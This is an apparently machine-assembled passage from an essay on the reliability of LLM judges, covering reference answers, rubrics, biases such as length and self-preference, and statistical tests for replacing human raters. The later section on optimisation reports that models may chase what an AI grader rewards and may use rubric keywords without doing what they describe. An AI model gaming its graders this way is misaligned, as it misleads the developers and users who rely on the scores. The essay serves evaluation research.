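A Polish legal exam gives some idea of what happens near the limit of a model's knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the smaller Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another LLM's grades for the models' performance differed substantially from the examiners' grades. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, since examiners can also disagree about legal writing.

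### Comparing takes skill too

A reference doesn't help a judge that compares badly. Thakur and colleagues chose trivia questions for their test because each comes with a list of accepted short answers, and people hardly disagree about which replies match. All the graders below worked from the same lists:

| Grader | Scott's pi with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Exact match with a listed answer | 0.32 |
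| Listed answer appears somewhere in the reply | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B, the best judge | 0.88 |
| One person, against the majority of three | 0.96 |

The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority they are compared with. Even so, the best judge of 2024 did worse than people on about the simplest grading task possible. Many of the judges sometimes marked replies wrong that were identical to a listed answer. But a judge's skill mattered much less for ranking the nine models. The ranking from the program that looks for a listed answer in the reply had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, and Mistral 7B's ranking had 0.98.

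Newer judges are far better at checking answers against a reference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Ten other models, given the verified answers, then marked its answers as correct or incorrect. Each model used three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 versions of the judge. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the lowest was 92.7%.

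These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most of the labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, at least 90% agreed on another 124, and the researchers settled the remaining 47 by hand. The average accuracy therefore could not fall below

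(429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600 = 0.90

even if the judges all shared the same mistakes. The unanimity is more informative. Ten models from seven developers would hardly give the same verdict on 429 such hard questions if each had to solve them alone.

### When many different answers are good

A reference can also mislead a judge when a prompt has several good answers. If a prompt asks for a novel by Jane Austen and the reference is *Emma*, a judge that compares too literally will mark *Persuasion* wrong. A list of accepted answers solves this for trivia, but nobody can list every good title for a news story. GPT-4 was too strict about titles in the Linköping study, probably for this reason.

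A judge that favors answers resembling the reference can lower scores and also make one model look better than another that is equally good. Suppose two models each write 60 good titles out of 100, and a judge passes every good title that resembles the reference but only half of the others. If 20 of the first model's good titles resemble the reference, it scores 20 + 40/2 = 40. If all 60 of the second model's do, it scores 60. The second model scores higher only because its titles are more like those of whoever wrote the references.

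Rubrics can get around this by stating what a good answer must contain without fixing its wording. Baig, Joren and Benton mention HealthBench and GDPval, both from 2025, as benchmarks that use experts' rubrics and preferences to evaluate realistic work with no single right answer.

A rubric helps more when it contains the experts' knowledge than when it only names the quality they look for. The criterion "States that adults should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" works as a small reference answer, because a judge can check it by finding that statement in the response. With "Is medically sound", the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge. The high kappas in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* and *iPrefBench* came from rubrics that contained the experts' knowledge, as notes or criteria that a judge could check one by one. Rubrics for research ideas mostly just name qualities.

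### Criteria without answers

Two recent studies compared LLM judges with experts on machine-written research ideas. *InsightPro* (2026) used three experts and six criteria, including novelty, importance and soundness. *IdeaScientist* (2026) used two experts. The figures are correlations:

| Study | Ideas | Between experts | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 | 0.57 | 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra), 0.43 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
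| *IdeaScientist* | 50 | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three judges) |

Both papers conclude that the judges are adequate substitutes. For *IdeaScientist*, the comparison favors the judges, because it is easier to correlate with the average of two experts than with one expert. By the formula for a typical rater, a third expert's correlation with that average would be about √(0.56 × 0.72) = 0.63. The judges' correlations are somewhat lower, although with 50 proposals each has a margin of error of about ±0.2.

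In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed more with the experts, as we would expect if judging an idea takes the same abilities as coming up with one. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as much as they agreed with one another on every criterion except soundness. Of all the criteria, soundness most requires a judge to work out whether the method would succeed, and it is also the one the experts agreed on least.

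A much larger comparison, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), found that LLM judges' ratings correlated weakly with 25,139 expert ratings. The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. The judges included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and the paper notes that judges and experts may have been rating different qualities. A developer who wants to use a judge to discard bad ideas would still have to check its lowest grades before trusting a correlation.

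### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

The hardest test so far is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field graded the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades.

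Before the discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they disagreed about what experiments would show, for example how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

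Discussion can correct a misreading more easily than it can resolve a difference in expectations, so the benchmark keeps only clear cases, in which a researcher graded two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both revised grades. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers graded the proposals in the same order about 77% of the time.

Nineteen models took the test at their highest reasoning effort. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the expert label 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and all the others were within two standard deviations of chance.

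With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, so a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. Luck could also explain the best result, because if 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it graded one proposal at a time, so it probably has some real ability.

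The gap to the experts is better established. It is 17 points, or about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are independent. They are not fully independent, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and a single proposal can appear in ten of them.

Baig and colleagues also varied what five of the models saw. The researchers' rubric helped all five, while examples of the researchers' preferences helped some and harmed others:

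| Model | No rubric or examples | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

Individual results are noisy, and even Kimi K3's 66% is well below the experts' 77%. The models' written reasons suggest why examples had both benefits and drawbacks. Models often used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, and this shortcut may not work on new proposals.

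A judge may also not follow its rubric. This rubric told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the models had focused on this anyway. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

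It is unclear how far this counts against LLM judges in general. One commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither side had made a proper effort, since the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. The time estimate is right, as the 15 proposals took 90 minutes of individual reading and 60 minutes of discussion. More time might improve both the labels and the models' verdicts.

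The way the proposals came about probably made the test harder for models too. Opus 4.6 also graded drafts and discarded the ones it thought weak. Many differences in quality that a language model can see had therefore gone before the researchers read anything, and what remained was more likely to be the kind that models miss. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six different systems, which gives a judge easier contrasts. If scores are normally distributed, GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 there corresponds to ordering

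1/2 + arcsin(0.59) / π = 70%

of pairs as the experts do. So a judge might be good enough to tell a strong idea generator from a weak one, but not to pick the best of several proposals from the same generator.

The labels are also preferences. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals, so a model that disagrees with the experts could sometimes be right about which research would succeed. That possibility doesn't matter to a developer who wants a stand-in for the experts' opinion.

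### How much the judge's design matters

Developers can't always supply a reference, but they control the prompt, the scale and the choice of model. Besides the exam questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested these choices on more than 1,000 short sentences that Grok 4.1 wrote with varying sentiment or toxicity. Ten people graded each sentiment sentence and 15 graded each toxicity sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined ten models, three prompts and four scales to make 120 judges for each quality.

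Most choices made little difference. After conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, a judge's average grade differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. On toxicity, alpha between the judges and the human average rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. If we treat the raters' own alpha of 0.68 as a correlation, the formula for a typical rater gives a correlation of about 0.81 between one person and the average of the other 14, so the judges followed the panel more closely than most of its members did. However, the judges and raters were grading single sentences written to span the whole scale, and high agreement is easier to reach on those than on a set of similar chatbot answers.

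The one bad choice was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral". Zero converts to 4 on the human scale, so a judge that gives 0 to a harmless sentence rates it three points too high. Making this mistake on one sentence in ten would be enough to produce the average error. A longer prompt that described each point on the scale reduced the error, and this reduction accounts for much of the benefit of long prompts.

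On the exam questions, the prompt mattered in a way that accuracy conceals. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they passed. With the longest, the share was 52.4%, while accuracy changed by less than half a point on average. Take a judge that makes 21 errors on 600 answers, which is about the average:

| Prompt | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Error in the model's score |
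|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 17 | 4 | +2.2 points |
| Longest | 11 | 10 | +0.2 points |

Two laboratories with equally accurate judges could thus report scores two points apart for the same model.

Switching the judge's model changed verdicts more than rewriting its prompt did. Two judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all the exam answers and on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. Two that differed only in the prompt disagreed on 2.5% and 17.5%. No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people on toxicity under four combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked ninth of ten under two others. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from the human average by more than a third.

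More reasoning effort had no detectable effect on the exam questions, but it raised Fable 5's score on research proposals by 12 points. The tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and more effort did not consistently improve the other models' scores on the proposals. Still, one would expect this pattern if a reference answer leaves the judge little to work out.

The best predictor of whether a judge will agree with people is whether it has a correct reference answer to a question with one right answer. The next best is the choice of judge model, which matters more when the reference is less complete. Rubrics help most when they contain the answer, and the wording of the prompt mainly changes which errors the judge makes. The evidence for these effects comes from different tasks, so their order is more certain than their sizes.

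A developer can test the most important condition before paying for any ratings. If some of the questions have known answers, the developer can estimate c directly by having the judge answer them. The judge can then grade the same model answers with and without the references. Where the two sets of grades differ a lot, the judge lacks the knowledge to grade alone, and the questions without references most need human raters.

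## Errors that favour one model over another

A judge's mistakes do much less harm to a comparison when they affect both models equally. The error in a model's score is the average score a judge would give it over very many answers, minus the score it deserves. For two models,

measured gap = true gap + (error for model A − error for model B)

- **Random error** averages out to zero for each model. It makes a comparison less certain, and grading more answers reduces it.
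- **Constant bias** moves both models' scores by the same amount. Both scores are wrong, but the gap between them is right.
- **Differential error** is larger, or points another way, for one of the models. It stays in the gap however many answers the judge grades.

Differential error is the only kind that can put the worse model first in expectation, and it does so when it favours that model by more than the true gap between the two. This can happen even if the judge applies the same rule to both models. In the three-grade example from Vossler and colleagues, the judge marked down middling answers, which only model A wrote.

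### A judge that rewards the worse model

An automatic judge might pass 90% of each model's good answers. It could still pass 40% of model B's bad answers and 20% of model A's, because B's are wordier.

| | True accuracy | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

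Model A is actually 10 points better than model B, but the judge's errors favour B by 13 points, so the judge scores B 3 points higher. If the judge had passed good answers at the same rate for both models, and bad answers at the same rate for both, it would have shrunk A's lead without reversing it. It ranks B above A once it passes more than 34% of B's bad answers.

Grading more answers makes the wrong result look more certain. With 100 answers per model, B comes out ahead about two times in three. With about 2,000, B's expected lead is large enough to be statistically significant.

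You also can't tell from the judge's overall agreement that its errors favour one model. It judges 161 of the 200 answers correctly (100 from each model), or 80.5%, which is close to the agreement rate that made LLM judges popular.

### Length and style

Length was the first source of differential error that researchers measured well. Dubois and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could win more often just by answering in more detail. Length may affect newer judges less. The 2026 audit of 21 judges found almost no relation between length and verdict, though Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one prompt and one definition of length bias.

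A better test changes length and quality separately. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026, unrelated to the 2024 paper by Thakur and colleagues) used some pairs in which the longer answer was the shorter one plus filler, and others in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. A judge that goes only by length prefers the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while a good judge prefers it only in the second.

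Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, with biases of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44 on a measure where 0 means no preference. A Claude model leaned slightly the other way (−0.12), so whether padding helps a model depends on which judge a developer uses. These four judges also picked the complete answer over the cut-off one 88% to 100% of the time, so they responded to completeness as well as length.

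The judge's prompt may matter too. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), judges with a detailed rubric gave wordy answers nearly the same high scores as before, while factual errors caused one of the largest drops in score.

A judge's bias towards longer replies does not always disturb its ranking of models. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken replies, using pairs that people had rated equal. Every judge significantly favoured the longer reply. But the judges' rankings of the models being tested still correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.9, because people had rated only about 20% of pairs equal and no model benefited more than the others. The same bias would have favoured one model over the others if that model had given unusually long replies.

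A developer who makes a model more concise is in that position. Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal constructed such a case with simulated scores for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). A student adds style rules to a prompt, which make the feedback from an interview-practice program shorter and raise its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge rewards length and scores the new version 0.08 points lower (95% confidence interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the student nearly drops a real improvement. Yet the judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human scores, which most researchers would call very good. (This statistic, unlike Pearson's r, also penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low.)

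There is less evidence on other features of style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident, authoritative tone among the features judges reward even when the content is wrong. If so, judges will favour a model that leaves out expressions of uncertainty over one that includes them. Chen and colleagues measured low sensitivity to deleted hedges, which also supports this.

### Preference for the judge's own output

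Developers often use the same few strong models as judges and as the models being judged. Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that judges favour their own answers. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied whether this self-preference correlates with a model's ability to recognise its own text. They found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than two weaker models did.

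A judge model that grades facts from its own knowledge accepts the mistakes it would make itself, so it can favour its own answers even if it has no preference for its own writing style.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure, the difference between a judge's scores for itself and for others, mixes bias with quality. Its alternative subtracts a trusted score for the same answer:

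self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − trusted score for that answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference in medical answers without a trusted score. For each answer, it compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments, so a plain win rate would have hidden its self-preference.

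This method probably overstates the bias a little, because an outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other answers down. In *UDA* (2025), some judges even underrated themselves. On Arena-Hard, judges' ratings of themselves differed from other judges' ratings of them by −38% to +90%.

In the medical study, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several possible explanations for self-preference: the model's answers may be better, they may be more familiar to it, or it may favour a certain style both when writing and when judging. The small effect of hiding names fits the last two explanations, since familiarity and style would influence verdicts on anonymous answers just as much. Hiding names is still worth doing, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports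 that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases verdicts in both directions.

Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found judges prefer models from their own family, including one that adjusted for answer quality. It also cites another in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Many estimates of family preference include the judge's scores for its own answers, so self-preference could account for the whole effect. *Who Judges Matters* avoids this by never having a judge score its own output.

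Self-preference could also distort comparisons between models and people. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical shortfall, in which Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart crammed with information where Epoch's designer had drawn a clean, simple one. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard in the next round.

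A judge that favoured its own output, or machine output in general, could make a model look closer to human performance than it is.

### Why high agreement does not prevent false findings

Researchers commonly check a judge against a sample of human ratings, report high agreement and then run significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this procedure for groups with equal true scores, adding to the judge's scores the kinds of noise and bias that studies of LLM judges describe. At the usual significance threshold, a sound test gives a false positive in 5% of such cases.

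On raw judge scores, the tests reported far more:

- For grades from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, as measured by the intraclass correlation or weighted kappa. It returned to 5% only above 0.99.
- For continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with Pearson's r.
- For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher Cohen's kappa did mean a lower risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

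These results seem paradoxical, but a simple example reproduces the pattern. Suppose two models are equally good, their answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge grades 200 different answers from each. The judge favours one model by 0.3 points on average. Only the random noise in its scores varies:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with true scores | Standard error of the gap | False positives |
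|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 85% |

The bias is 0.3 points in every row, but it is statistically significant only when the judge is precise enough. It barely affects the correlation, because it is small compared with the differences between single answers. Averaging removes most of those differences, so a test of averages detects the bias easily. Only nearly perfect agreement would rule out a bias of this size.

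For pass-or-fail verdicts, kappa limits how many verdicts are wrong, but the errors can still favour one model. If half of each model's answers are good, a kappa of 0.81 means that 9.5% of the verdicts are wrong. If one model's errors are split evenly between good answers that fail and bad answers that pass, while the other's are all bad answers that pass, the second model scores 9.5 points too high. With 200 answers per model, a test would then find a significant difference between these equally good models nearly half the time.

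Arawjo's figure of 37% depends on the biases in the simulation, some of them severe, so it isn't a forecast for a typical judge. When Arawjo removed the bias and left only noise, false positives stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. The danger therefore comes from differential error, which a single agreement figure across all answers can't rule out.

### A false finding from real student responses

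Arawjo also shows this in an invented study that uses real essays and real LLM judges. A researcher wants to know whether students write better responses on some topics than on others. There are 860 responses on four topics, too many to grade by hand, so the researcher averages the scores of six LLM judges from six companies. The judges get expert-graded examples from other topics. To validate the judges, the researcher and a colleague grade 30 randomly chosen responses per topic without knowing which topic each comes from. Weighted kappa is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale.

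The judges' scores differ significantly between topics overall (p = 0.00019) and for three of the six pairs of topics. On a scale from 1 to 5, responses on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than those on positive attitudes.

These differences between topics came from the judges' errors. Two trained raters had also graded every essay, and their scores don't differ detectably between topics (p = 0.47), with topic averages all between 3.06 and 3.15. On average, the judges rated essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. Nobody would notice errors this small in a single essay, but with 176 to 297 essays per topic they were enough to produce a very small p-value.

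A different validation sample would not have prevented the false finding. Arawjo redrew the 30 responses per topic 300 times, and the median kappa was 0.63. The false finding stayed the same each time because it depends on the judges' scores for all 860 responses. A correction based on the human-rated sample usually removed it.

Arawjo picked these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case can't be used to estimate how often judges create false findings. The six judges were also small or fairly old models. But the procedure was more careful than much published work, and judges can create the same kind of false finding when they compare models instead of topics. Responses from different models differ in length, tone and layout at least as much as essays on different topics do.

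### What happens when developers optimise for the score

A judge that is fair today may become unfair once developers use its scores to choose or train models. Choosing alone is enough. Suppose a developer makes many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed across versions, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

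variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the judge's errors)

Suppose the judge's error varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points. Early in a project, when the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 92% (100/109) of a version's measured lead is real on average. Late in the project, when the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 1 point, only 10% is. The developer is then mostly selecting for whatever the judge overrates. A larger set of test questions doesn't help if the errors are systematic.

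Training against the judge can increase these errors further, because it produces answers unlike any in the original validation. If the judge gives a little extra credit for length, confident wording or bullet lists, training will tend to increase them until they no longer earn credit. The untrained model used for comparison doesn't change, so a harmless constant bias becomes a differential error that favours the trained model.

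Fine-tuning a model on a few good answers may be enough to raise its score from an automatic judge. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small number of high-scoring answers, and its scores from a GPT judge on 92 new questions rose significantly. Some of that gain may be real, since the model was imitating good answers. To show that the judge's scores had become less valid, researchers would have to find that human ratings rose less than the judge's.

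*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* describes how a system can gain an advantage more directly, by seeing the rubric and using its keywords without doing what they describe. It suggests keeping the detailed criteria from the system under evaluation, or using separate rubrics for generating and grading answers.

Current models show signs of this, though the evidence is an informal impression from use rather than a measurement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

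A judge that compares short answers with a correct reference can remain useful after a model has been trained on its scores, because it leaves the model little to exploit. The risk of exploitation is greatest for long, open-ended answers, where a judge has to rely on signs of quality. For these, an agreement study on last year's models provides little evidence of how accurately the judge will rate a model trained on its scores. Developers need new human ratings of the trained model's answers and a final judge that wasn't used in training. Even then, a judge from a related family may share the same weaknesses.

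### How to look for differential error

The most direct check is to compare judge and human ratings separately for each model. In the example at the start of this section, Cohen's kappa is 0.60 for all 200 answers, but 0.71 for A's answers and 0.50 for B's. That difference is a reason to look closer.

Measuring agreement separately for each model still isn't enough, because it ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models, wrongly passing 10 of one model's and wrongly failing 10 of the other's. Its agreement with human graders is 90% for both models, but its estimate of the gap between their pass rates is off by 20 percentage points. So the figure to report for each model is the judge's average score minus the human average on the same answers.

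To check for length bias, a developer can compare the models on pairs of answers of about equal length. If B's lead disappears, the judge may be favouring longer answers, but B's longer answers may also have been more complete. Pairs that people rated equal, as in *AudioJudge*, help separate the two explanations, because a judge without length bias should not systematically choose the longer answer. Adding filler to some of A's answers and grading them again takes even less work and needs no human ratings.

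Position bias favours one model when that model's answers always come first. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons. The model shown first wins 40% of comparisons on merit and another 20% by position, for a total of 60%. Running every comparison in both orders brings its win rate back to 50%. This does not correct length bias or self-preference, because neither depends on the order of the answers.

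The developer can check for self-preference by having judges from other companies grade the same answers and seeing whether the suspect judge ranks its own model family higher than they do. If all the judges share a bias, only human ratings will reveal it.

These checks find large differential errors more easily than they rule out small ones. With human ratings of 100 answers per model, the 13-point difference in error between A and B is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so it is barely detectable. Reducing that uncertainty to 3 points takes about 1,600 rated answers per model, and a developer with that many ratings can compare the models without a judge. It usually makes more sense to assume some differential error and correct for it with a smaller random sample of human ratings.

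## Tests for replacing a human rater

When a panel of raters can't keep up with the work, a developer can hire another person or add an LLM judge. A replacement test checks whether the LLM would do the job about as well as the extra person. The LLM's agreement with human raters can't show this without the human ceiling, which is how well the raters agree with each other, so the test compares the LLM with single raters on the same answers. It also needs a rule for how close the LLM must come to those raters and how certain the developer must be that it does.

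### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A p-value above 0.05 in a test for a difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal. It means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) calls its question-answering system comparable to a rival, HippoRAG 2, on two benchmarks because the difference in LLM-judge scores is not statistically significant. The systems may well be equally good, but the non-significant result doesn't show it.

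Suppose a person matches the panel's verdict on 80% of 50 answers, and an LLM matches it on 70% of another 50. The p-value is 0.25, so the difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the LLM being 27 points worse than the person to 7 points better. With 500 answers each and the same percentages, the p-value is 0.0002. If researchers accept the LLM whenever the difference is not significant, an LLM that is worse than the person is therefore more likely to pass when they collect fewer ratings.

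Replacement tests reverse the burden of proof. They start from the assumption that the LLM falls short by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it passes only if the data rule this out. In a **non-inferiority** test, the LLM must be no worse than people by more than the margin. In an **equivalence** test, it must also be no better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, non-inferiority requires the lower end of the 90% confidence interval to lie above minus the margin. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie inside the margin on both sides. With a margin of 5 points:

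| LLM minus person | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 to +4 | no | not shown | not shown |
| −2 | −3.6 to −0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | −3.3 to +3.3 | no | yes | yes |
| +7 | +5.4 to +8.6 | yes | yes | no |

The LLM in the second row is significantly worse than the person, but by too little to matter. The LLM in the last row fails the equivalence test because it is better than the person by more than the margin. A developer who wants accurate scores has no reason to reject it for that, so a non-inferiority test is usually the right choice. Equivalence tests suit studies of disagreement among people.

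### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs at least three raters:

1. Hold out one rater, j.
2. For each answer, score how well the LLM matches the remaining raters, and how well rater j matches them. For labels, the score is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical grades, it is minus the root-mean-square distance from their grades.
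3. Calculate ρ_LLM, the share of answers on which the LLM scores at least as high as rater j, and ρ_j, the share on which rater j scores at least as high as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_LLM > ρ_j − ε with a one-sided paired t-test. The margin ε is a credit to the LLM for being cheaper and faster.
5. Do the same for every other rater, and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
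6. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of raters for whom the corrected test succeeds. The LLM passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose raters A, B and C and an LLM each mark 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Answers | LLM sides with the majority | LLM takes the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 8 | 6 | 2 |
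| C disagrees with A and B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Hold out A first. Where B and C disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so A and the LLM tie. Where B and C agree, the LLM beats A on the 12 answers where A stood alone and the LLM sided with the other two. A beats the LLM on the 10 answers where the LLM contradicted everyone. The remaining 78 answers are ties, so ρ_LLM is 0.90 and ρ_A is 0.88. Holding out B and then C gives the rest:

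| Held out | ρ_LLM | ρ_j | p-value with ε = 0.10 | p-value with ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.021 |

The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% and allows for the tests being related. It sorts the m p-values and compares the i-th smallest with

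(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three raters, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. With ε = 0.10, the LLM wins only against A, so ω is 1/3 and the LLM fails. With ε = 0.15, it wins against all three and passes.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The LLM in the example would therefore fail if the ratings came from crowdworkers but pass if the same ratings came from trained raters. The margins differ because expert time costs more, so replacing it saves more.

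### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that range from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. Two of the LLMs could not read images, which left 56 combinations of LLM and dataset. With plain instructions, the published winning rate is at least 0.5 in 25 of them. Five or six LLMs passed on each of the two restaurant datasets and on one about climate journalism, but none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. With four worked examples in the prompt, two LLMs reached an average winning rate above 0.5 on random subsets of SummEval.

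The failure on MT-Bench is notable because that dataset supplied the best-known evidence for LLM judges, but the result is weak evidence against them. The version in this test had only 120 comparisons, with about two raters each, so holding one rater out usually left a single person to compare with. 77% of the time, GPT-4o matched that person at least as well as the held-out expert did. A judge that deserves to pass can easily fail a test with so little data.

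Verdicts also varied within datasets. On the skin photographs, all the LLMs passed the test for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, they all passed the test for sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria. An LLM can therefore pass on a dataset as a whole even though it should not replace human raters on some of the criteria.

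The test can pass an LLM that mostly gives the most common label. Mistral 7B's grades on SummEval correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, yet it passed on consistency. The experts' majority grade for consistency was 5 for 89% of the summaries, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. According to Calderon and colleagues, an LLM that gave every summary a 5 would also pass, because it would tie on at least 89% of them. They propose weighting each answer by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that rare labels count as much in total as common ones.

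For most datasets, 50 to 100 rated answers were enough for the best LLM to pass with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, it typically took 100 to 150.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ask whether an LLM can go unnoticed in a group of human raters. Their Statistical Turing Test replaces each rater in turn with the LLM, recalculates Krippendorff's alpha for the group, and tests whether the average is equivalent to the alpha of the all-human group. The equivalence margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of human raters, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5.

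They tried GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens and on crowdworkers' ratings of whether political statements checked by PolitiFact were true. As a control, they also replaced raters with random labels:

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the LLM | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
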